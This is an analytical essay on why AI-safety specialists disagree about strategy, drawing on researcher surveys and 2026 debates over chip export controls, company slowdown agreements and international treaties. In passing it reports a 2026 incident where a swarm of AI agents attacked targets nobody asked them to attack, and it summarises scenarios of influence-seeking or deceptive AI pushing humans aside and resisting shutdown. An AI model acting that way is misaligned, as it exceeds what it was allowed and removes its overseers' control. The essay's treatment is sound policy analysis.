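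Two of the most important questions are how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* uses them to compare three strategies. Cooperative development works best when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy, and it carries the least risk of its own. Strategic advantage, in which one side tries to stay ahead, is the riskiest strategy, but it becomes more attractive when timelines are shorter or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if other countries seem unlikely to cooperate. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short, but it is the least likely to be achievable.

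On this analysis, someone whose timelines keep shrinking might move from favoring cooperation to favoring competition, and then to favoring a moratorium. A survey analysis that assumes a linear relationship between timelines and preferred plans could miss that pattern. Extremely short timelines also make a moratorium more necessary while leaving less time to negotiate it.

Specialists also disagree about how much a lead in AI would matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one doctrine which holds that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The owner could, for example, produce new weapons of mass destruction or machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy, and could destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher cited in the paper, thinks that a lead of only months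 could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerates. People who doubt these military effects have much less reason to join an AI race or fear losing it.

People who expect a sudden acceleration may still prefer different plans. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* considers when a plan for one power to dominate AI could work. That power would need either a large lead or AI systems that are easy to control, so that it had time to make them safe before using them. Fast progress could turn a small lead into a large advantage, but a country that is six months ahead may also have only six months for safety work. If control is easy, that might be plenty of time, and racing looks attractive. Otherwise, fast progress is a reason to want an agreement. Expecting a sudden acceleration could therefore raise or lower support for racing, depending on views about control, and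 an analyst who looked only at beliefs about acceleration might wrongly conclude that they didn't matter.

Some specialists choose a plan that depends on fewer forecasts. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity. They reject the assumption that making AI safer must slow it down, and look for policies that reduce risk with little effect on innovation. BlueDot teaches this as a strategy for people who don't know which forecast is right. It also points out that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as a "normal technology", arrive at similar policies from a very different forecast.

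### Which catastrophe researchers expect

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett measured one set of beliefs that might divide specialists. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The survey described five:

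- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AI systems, trained in ways that accidentally make them seek influence, eventually push humans aside
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses some of its influence over the future
- developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic
- someone misuses AI on purpose.

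There was also an option for anything else.

The median answers were between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for the "other" option. The five medians were similar because researchers with strong but different opinions cancelled one another out, not because the typical researcher thought the scenarios about equally likely. Almost everyone (96 per cent) gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less, and 64 per cent did so for at least three. Each scenario also had at least one supporter who gave it 70 per cent or more.

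Answers like these could easily reverse someone's priorities. Suppose two respondents both put the total risk at 10 per cent. One attributes 70 per cent of it to war and 5 per cent to a single hostile AI, and the other has those figures the other way round. A programme that halves the danger of war removes

0.5 × 0.70 × 10 = 3.5 percentage points

of risk for the first person, and

0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.25 points

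for the second. They disagree by a factor of 14 about the value of the same work, and would disagree just as much, in reverse, about a programme that halves the danger from a single hostile AI.

Clarke and his colleagues published only an abbreviated version of their results, without ratings of goals, so readers can't check whether respondents reasoned this way. Respondents might have had little confidence in such calculations, since the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die).

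Since their first year in the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely the single hostile AI scenario was. Some may have done so because they decided another catastrophe would probably happen first, rather than because they found the scenario less plausible in itself. If people choose goals according to their forecasts, many of these respondents should have changed their goals too.

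Respondents also gave a median 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, rising to 25 per cent if people from longtermism and related movements put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. The means were closer together, at 23 and 32 per cent. By either measure, respondents expected this work to reduce the risk substantially, though many of them were assessing the value of their own jobs.

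### Employers and disciplines

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He reached about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research, and second because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 per cent for the first question and 30 per cent for the second. Individual answers ranged from about 2 per cent on both to 98 and 96 per cent.

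Someone whose two answers are far apart presumably sees more for governance to do. One respondent put 20 per cent on too little research but 90 per cent on AI systems not doing as intended, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient to avoid disaster. Another gave 10 and 12 per cent, partly because companies might ignore what the researchers told them. But the comments show that people read the questions differently, and several said their own numbers were unstable.

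Bensinger plotted technical and strategy researchers separately but left the analysis to others. His post contains one small comparison, covering 19 technical and strategy researchers at a handful of leading institutes and companies. Eleven of them put the chance of disaster from too little technical research above 10 per cent. Ten of those 11 were among the 15 technical researchers, so only one of the four strategy researchers gave such a high answer. Strategy researchers may have been less worried about a shortage of technical work, but if the 11 high answers had fallen at random among the 19 people, the four strategy researchers would have had one or none of them about 18 per cent of the time.

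Answers differed more obviously by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what was intended, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80 per cent, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21. MIRI's staff may have become pessimistic by talking to one another, or pessimists may have been more likely to join. People who share an employer tend to share beliefs, and probably goals too, so a correlation between beliefs and goals might reflect only where people work.

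The two surveys' results are hard to reconcile. Respondents to Clarke's survey gave a median probability of 10 per cent to catastrophe from any AI-related cause, including deliberate misuse, whereas Bensinger's gave 30 per cent to a narrower category of risk. In a discussion of the results, Clarke pointed out that MIRI staff made up about 19 per cent of Bensinger's respondents with a stated affiliation and 2 per cent of his own. Bensinger noticed that Clarke's form offered 14 probabilities below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal.

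### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed people further from the governance community. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 responses, about 10 per cent. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5 and said when they thought people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

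The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that anyone can switch off a misbehaving AI and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Respondents with the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about switching AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built.

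Among the surveys with published figures, this is some of the most direct evidence that people's beliefs go together with what they want to happen. However, when to build AGI is a very broad question, and two people who want to wait could disagree about every policy for bringing that about. Field drew a link between two answers when their correlation was at least 0.25, so a link can be as weak as the one between timelines and risk estimates at the 2026 summit. (He describes the link between preferred timing and views on risk as one of the strongest.)

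His sample is also of little use for learning about AI safety specialists. Every average he reports for that group is a multiple of one seventh, allowing for rounding, so the group probably had seven people. Most of them came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. They differed sharply from the other respondents on some points. On whether anyone can always switch off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 1.29, against 2.93 among academics.

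Field suggests that sceptics may doubt the risks because they don't know the research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

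An experiment within the survey could have helped to settle this. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary magazine article about AI, then asked them again how much they agreed with the nine statements. Their opinions barely changed. He takes this as a sign of stable worldviews, which may be right, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether information can change an expert's mind.

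### What people say their work is for

Interviews let people explain how their beliefs lead to their goals. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them to imagine that the field had prevented an existential catastrophe and to say how.

Eight interviewees mentioned technical solutions, such as thorough safety tests and better ways to supervise AI systems. Seven mentioned regulation, though two others were unenthusiastic about it. Six mentioned spreading safety-minded habits among AI developers, and four thought anything that improves society's understanding of the problem would help. Three wanted to slow AI development down, and one opposed a slowdown. These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every conversation.

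Some interviewees explicitly tied the plans they favoured to what they expected from AI. Ben Cottier wasn't optimistic about finding a good way to align AI quickly, so he wanted to gain time to try many approaches. Evan Hubinger considered research into models' inner workings essential because he thought deception was the main danger in AI systems and that only a detailed understanding of those workings could rule it out. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent and the chance that AI locks in extreme inequality at about 5 per cent. She supported open-source AI because it would give ordinary people access to the technology.

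Belrose accepted that open models make misuse easier but didn't think terrorism was a big enough danger to outweigh the benefits. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open-source models as an existential threat in itself. The two may disagree about the factual question of how much harm a malicious group could do with an open model. They may also disagree about how bad it would be for a small elite to control AI, which evidence about terrorists wouldn't settle.

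Alex Turner would have preferred AI to develop more slowly, but he opposed proposals to pause it because he saw them as a panicked response to dangers he considered baseless. He objected to the reasoning behind a pause as much as to its effects. A poll that asked whether he wanted slower AI would have grouped him with the supporters of a pause.

Richard Ngo mostly tried not to give a theory of change for his work. He wanted good institutions doing good science, and argued that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict. A handful of interviewees thought that people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact. Specialists like these don't derive their goals from a forecast, so a pollster couldn't infer much about their goals from their forecasts.

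McLean chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, but everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised its views. People also tend to give tidy reasons for choices they made for other reasons, such as where they found a job. The interviews are therefore good evidence that specialists think their goals follow from their beliefs, but weaker evidence that those goals actually do.

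### Is the disagreement about facts?

If specialists disagreed about goals mainly because their forecasts differed, those who came to share the same forecasts would also come to share most of their goals. The forecasts would have to include political ones, such as whether China would keep an agreement.

To test whether specialists' beliefs shape their goals, a survey must at least ask the same people about both. Clarke's group and Bensinger published beliefs without ratings of goals. Rethink Priorities collected both from its 107 respondents but left the results out of its public posts. The remaining evidence is Field's correlations, mostly among people who don't work in the field, and the 2026 summit, where people who expected AGI sooner were keener to spend more on misaligned AI. Both results fit the claim that beliefs shape goals, but they would also fit if people picked up their forecasts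 and goals together from colleagues.

A weak correlation wouldn't refute the claim either, because noisy answers make correlations look smaller than they are. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one answer × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the share of the variation in an answer that reflects a stable opinion. If the true correlation between a belief and a goal is 0.6 and only half the variation in each answer is stable, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Respondents in both 2020 and 2021 said that they had little confidence in their numbers, so some loss of this kind is likely.

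It would be more convincing to see people's goals change after their beliefs do. Field's reading experiment could have tested this, but the texts hardly changed anyone's beliefs. Muehlhauser's change of mind about subsidies for chip factories is an example of a goal changing after beliefs did, but one person's account can't show how often this happens.

A pollster could also tell respondents which facts to assume. They would rate each goal as usual, then rate it again on the assumption that, for example, AGI arrives in 2032, alignment proves moderately hard and China is willing to negotiate. If their disagreement comes from those facts, it should shrink. Suppose the standard deviation of the ratings falls from 1.5 points to 1. The share of the original variance that the stated facts explain is

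1 − 1² / 1.5² ≈ 56%.

The other 44 per cent would come from noise, differences in values and facts the question left out. None of the surveys described here has published results of this kind.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from people using the same terms differently. Marsh complains that AGI strategy has no shared vocabulary, and that people jump between a Manhattan Project, an Apollo Project and a "CERN for AI" (after the European physics laboratory) without much discussion of how to get there or what would follow. Two respondents could reject each other's "CERN" even if both would accept the institution the other has in mind.

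People also differ in their values. One reader of Convergence Analysis's proposal mentioned people such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who the reader said would be content for AI to succeed humanity. Someone with that view could agree with all of a safety researcher's forecasts and still oppose the researcher's goals. The specialists in these polls probably have smaller differences, such as over how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction. A pollster could measure that directly by asking how large a risk of extinction they would accept to remove a 10 per cent risk of permanent dictatorship.

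## Three contested goals: compute governance, coordination between AI companies, and international agreements

Delaney and colleagues judged policy objectives against their nine strategic visions for advanced AI. They found that most of the visions go better if models are hard to steal, but only some go better if the United States gets further ahead of China.

Compute governance, coordination between AI companies and international agreements all restrain someone, and specialists disagree about who should be restrained and how those people would respond. In this respect, the three goals are more like extending one country's lead in AI, which leaves another country further behind, than like preventing model theft. Hardly anyone's plan would work if a powerful model were stolen, because whoever is supposed to decide who may use it no longer could.

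### A longer lead under two visions

People who hold what Behrens, Alfour and Miotti call the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to give the first country to have it a decisive advantage. In Parikh's scenario for how this could end well, the United States uses sanctions, diplomatic pressure and occasional displays of its technology to discourage arms races, and supervises AI development everywhere else. A long lead is valuable in this scenario because it leaves time for safety work.

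Someone who wants a lasting balance of power considers how China's leaders would see the same lead. If they expect to be defenceless in two years, they have a reason to sabotage American data centres now or to rush an untested system into service.

Some invented numbers show how little the two sides need to disagree about. Suppose that using a very powerful system before the safety work is finished carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. With a six-month lead, American developers have a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, and with a twelve-month lead they have a 60 per cent chance. The longer lead cuts the risk from

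0.7 × 20 = 14 per cent to 0.4 × 20 = 8 per cent.

The supporter of dominance thinks China could do little in response, so the risk of war only rises from 2 to 4 per cent. Adding the two risks gives 16 per cent with the short lead and 12 with the long one. The supporter of a balance expects the risk of war to rise from 2 to 12 per cent, which gives 16 and 20. They agree about the technology and about the value of extra time, and differ only about China's reaction. (Many supporters of a balance also worry about what the winner would do with so much power, and more time for safety research doesn't help with that.)

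*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations, while also developing verification technology and keeping diplomatic options open. This combination makes sense if China would rather sign an agreement than fall further behind. But a country that expects to grow weaker also has reason to doubt that the stronger side will keep its word later, so China might sign under pressure without much trust in the agreement.

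### Compute governance

Compute governance relies on AI developers needing advanced chips, few companies being able to make them, and chips being physical objects that can be counted. If all this holds, a government can refuse chips to a reckless developer, or require a careful one to accept inspections in exchange for them. Fewer developers then build dangerous systems, and those who do have to start later or work under supervision.

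Companies' spending shows their need for hardware. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure that five large technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025. The agency expected this to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Not all of this pays for chips, but the companies would be unlikely to spend so much if they could build leading models without large data centres.

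In addition, only a few companies can make the chips, which require some of the world's most sophisticated equipment and a type of memory that is in short supply. A government can apply controls at any of these bottlenecks if it has authority over the companies involved or can persuade a government that does.

Better algorithms make the controls weaker over time because they reduce the number of chips a given model requires. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that the requirement halves every year. After ten years a developer needs

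100,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 98 chips,

and after twenty years a single chip is more than enough. If each halving takes two years instead, the requirement is still 98 chips after twenty years. Whether control of data centres could sustain a temporary ban for ten or twenty years therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

Supporters can answer that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. The most capable systems will still come from large data centres, so any new danger will probably appear there first, and everyone else will have some time to prepare before small groups can reproduce it. Running a model also takes hardware. Someone who trains a model on 98 chips might need thousands to run it as a large team of agents. I think this reply succeeds, but it only shows that compute governance can delay small groups, and a plan that relies on compute governance needs some use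 for that delay.

Export controls may also speed up the growth of a rival chip industry. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that American restrictions are giving Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese firms a home market that subsidies never could. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, have to buy at home, and the revenue pays for better Chinese designs. Castellano writes for investors and is mainly concerned with Nvidia's sales. The worry for compute governance is that Washington has no control over chips that Chinese firms design, make and sell in China. But money alone doesn't remove the manufacturing bottlenecks, so the controls could still hold China back for years while they strengthen its industry. That trade-off may be well worth accepting for someone who expects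 AGI by 2030, but probably not for someone who expects it in 2045.

The events of 2026 cast the most doubt on the idea that governments can keep track of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. The estimate rests on the firm's own data, but even a tenth as many chips would be enough for a very large training run. On 3 December a Senate committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

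TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies barred from buying leading Nvidia processors could still rent time on them abroad, so they did not need to smuggle chips. Confirming that every chip was in its recorded location would not have shown who was using it. Compute governance therefore needs rules for cloud companies as well as for exporters.

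American policy on chip exports has changed direction more than once. The Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The department then tightened controls with a new rule on overseas access to advanced computing, which requires licences for exports and re-exports. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lawmakers were also examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

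These events made it easier for the United States to restrict China's access to chips. The rental rule closes a large gap, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation. But monitoring chips worldwide has become harder, because a large number have already gone missing and Chinese firms have more reason to make their own. So 2026 went fairly well for specialists who value compute governance for the lead it gives America, but less well for those who want to use it to verify a treaty.

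### Coordination between AI companies

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival. If the leading companies slow down together, none falls behind the others, and all gain time for safety research. Sharing safety research could help even if no company slows down. For a slowdown to reduce existential risk, the companies have to want it, it has to be legal, each company has to keep its word, outsiders must not catch up too soon, and researchers have to use the time well.

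Until 2026, it was easy to doubt that AI companies wanted to coordinate. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

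Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably on the day he published. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major laboratories, but noted that other pressures to move fast remained.

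#### The antitrust problem

Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The complaint relies largely on the chief executives' public statements of 12 September. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

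The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. American antitrust law targets agreements between rivals, not similar decisions they make separately, so the case depends heavily on whether a court treats three public replies to an essay as an agreement. Shared safety research seems less vulnerable to this complaint than an agreement to slow down, since customers lose nothing when a company learns to make its models more reliable.

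Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws.

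Hawley worries that the companies would use an exemption to stifle competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection, although he agrees that commercial racing is dangerous. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

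A law that sets the same limits for everyone would answer both men better than a waiver would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei moved in that direction by outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pace development more generally. Companies obeying such a law wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. But Congress would have to pass the legislation, and Republicans have mostly shared Trump's opposition.

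#### Cheating and catching up

Even a legal agreement can collapse if a company gains by breaking it. Suppose that each month in which two rivals both hold back is worth 3 to each of them, a month in which both race is worth 1, and a month of racing while the other holds back is worth 5. If one cheats, the other finds out after *k* months and both race from then on. Let *p* be the probability, each month, that the contest is still undecided a month later. Keeping the agreement pays as long as

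3 ≥ 5 × (1 − pᵏ) + 1 × pᵏ,

which simplifies to pᵏ ≥ 0.5. If *p* is 0.9, the agreement survives as long as cheats are caught within six months. If *p* is 0.7, they have to be caught within one. So the faster AI advances, the sooner someone has to notice a violation.

That is the best argument for embedded evaluators, who could notice a secret training run within days. Anthropic committed to admitting them regardless of what its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with some. But evaluators at one company can't detect cheating at another, so the whole industry would have to take part.

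Companies outside the agreement set another limit. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and cut their pace by half. After a year they have made six months of progress, the Chinese companies have made twelve, and the lead is gone. The slowdown has given researchers six extra months. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains less each month, and the total is the same. In general, if the leaders work at a fraction *s* of full speed, their lead of *L* months lasts for *t* months, where

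L = (1 − s) × t,

and the right-hand side is also the extra time they gain. They can't gain more time than the length of their lead unless the others slow down too.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With a six-month lead, developers can gain that much time only if their Chinese competitors also slow down, either by choice or because they lack chips. If export controls held Chinese developers to three quarters of full speed in the example above, the lead would last two years and the gain would double to twelve months. This helps to explain why Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China. The calculation slightly underestimates the time gained, since followers who copy the leaders will slow down somewhat when there is less to copy.

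Extra time is also useful only if researchers can do something with it. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour, and that current models offer far more to study. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may agree with every earlier step and still expect an extra year to change little.

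#### Influence without an agreement

Anthropic's theory of change relies on rivals copying its responsible practices without any agreement between them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. Because the rivals make no deal, they run less risk under antitrust law, and because each is pursuing its own advantage, they have less reason to cheat. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field. The method also seems unlikely to produce a real slowdown, because a company that holds back a better model gives its customers a reason to leave.

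On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president's endorsement of common safety practices should make companies less nervous about adopting them, but the accord doesn't slow anyone down.

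Common safety practices were therefore a good deal more attainable at the end of 2026 than a year before. The people who would have to carry out an agreed slowdown had publicly supported one for the first time, but the lawsuit then gave their lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing it. On balance, a slowdown had probably become more attainable too, though mainly through legislation that did not yet exist.

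### International agreements

An agreement between states could solve the problem of outsiders catching up. If the United States and China both limit dangerous AI development and can check that the other is complying, neither has to choose between safety and its competitive position. Attendees of the 2026 summit put relations between the two countries among the areas most in need of resources. For an agreement to work, governments must want limits, agree on what they are, detect violations, and respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage.

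The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the strongest position in favour. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI, including an American national project and private development with little government interference. It concludes that only one avoids an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe. In that scenario, humanity builds an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it to stop dangerous work.

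The most useful part of the proposal is that it separates building the switch from deciding to use it. Governments that see no need to halt AI development today could still prepare to verify a halt. Amodei considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and MIRI could nevertheless support much of the same work on verification.

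#### Mistrust and secrecy

Critics doubt that verification can work between rivals. China and the United States each suspect the other of cheating, and the inspections that could show whether they are would expose commercial and military secrets. A country has more to hide as it uses AI more in its armed forces. If a government refuses inspectors, its rival can't easily tell whether it is breaking the agreement or complying but protecting other secrets in the same building.

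*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on technology that would let mutually distrustful parties verify an agreement. Inspectors might be able to enforce a limit on large training runs without reading anyone's code or learning much else, if they could confirm how many chips a site holds and whether it is running a single very large training job. The method has to be reliable enough for a state to rely on it for its security, and a cautious government will probably want to see it tested on its own data centres before it signs an agreement.

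Smuggling makes it harder to count each side's chips. If SemiAnalysis is right that the stock in China is about a million chips, it would be enough for ten simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each. Under an agreement, each side would first have to declare what it owns, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' records. China would then have to admit to holding chips that American law forbade it to buy. An amnesty might persuade China to admit this, but an American president would find an amnesty hard to defend while Congress is investigating the smugglers.

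#### Who signed what in 2026

Washington and Beijing took a modest step. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Mistrust is less of an obstacle to a hotline because it restricts neither side and needs no inspectors. It could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it gives officials some practice in dealing with each other.

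The chip rules worked in the opposite direction. The United States tightened them just as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Someone who believes in negotiating from strength would call that good timing, but China's leaders may well have taken it as evidence that the United States wants to win the race rather than end it.

On 9 November, France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which says no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It says results are urgently needed on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and it commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms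 sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are among the most important American developers, signed the declaration, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. It would be a weak basis for a slowdown, because Google, Meta and every Chinese company would remain free to continue while the signatories held back. The absences matter less for evaluation standards, because a company loses little by testing its models more carefully than its rivals do, and a standard that enough companies use may spread to the rest.

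Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. The Security Council had already met on AI on 23 September. So governments were taking the subject more seriously, and modest agreements on incidents and testing had become easier to reach. There is much less sign of progress towards binding limits on development, which need the consent of the United States and China. Countries could plausibly agree on shared rules for reporting incidents by Guterres's deadline, but a cap on training runs would first require the two governments to tell each other how many chips they have.

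## What a poll can and cannot settle

In the late summer of 2023, Ajeya Cotra polled people in the field before her team at Open Philanthropy launched two funding programmes. One would pay for benchmarks that test how well AI agents carry out difficult real-world tasks. The other would pay for studies and forecasts of what large language models could soon do and how they would affect the world. In its call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wrote that almost no existing benchmarks measured progress towards extreme abilities, such as automating much of AI research.

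Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, since better measurements can attract investors and help developers improve their models. But she thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. If powerful AI was close, the measurements would help convince people of it, and companies and governments could tie precautions to what a model can do.

*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) asked whether two Open Philanthropy requests for proposals (RFPs) would do good or harm. It went to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. Eleven answered "positive", 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn. Open Philanthropy launched both programmes.

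Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53 per cent) would still have been in favour and 18 (38 per cent) against. Cotra had wanted to know whether a majority of informed people would stop the project, and there was no such majority on her list.

In her poll, "positive" meant that a respondent was as confident as they ever get on disputed questions of AI strategy, so someone who never goes much above 55 per cent on such questions could choose it at 55 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered "positive" and added that he wasn't confident the programmes would do more good than harm.

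The written comments include conditions and doubts that the totals omit. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive but said his view depended on the grants. A $5 million project to train a leading model on many different games seemed bad to him, while smaller projects that adjusted existing models for less than $1 million were probably good. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the programmes would help. He thought the tests might create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding once they revealed a danger.

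The funder later came to share some of this concern about quality, and published a call for better work titled *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*. The 25 supporters may still have been right, because weak tests may be better than none. But a vote on whether to fund a kind of research couldn't show how good the research would be.

A commenter objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she had chosen the recipients, and her email began with what she wanted to launch. The survey wasn't anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to agree with her. Cotra had tried to include the main schools of thought, among them academics, AI company staff, policy specialists and MIRI. She asked respondents to name people or groups she had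 missed, and nobody did.

### The unilateralist's curse

Cotra ran the poll to guard against a problem described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When many well-meaning people can each start a project alone, it goes ahead if just one of them thinks it is a good idea. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

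Suppose that a project would do harm, that *n* people could each start it, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of error, this is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The trouble in the example arises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, not because anyone is selfish or unusually careless. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, even though its average estimate tends to get closer to it.

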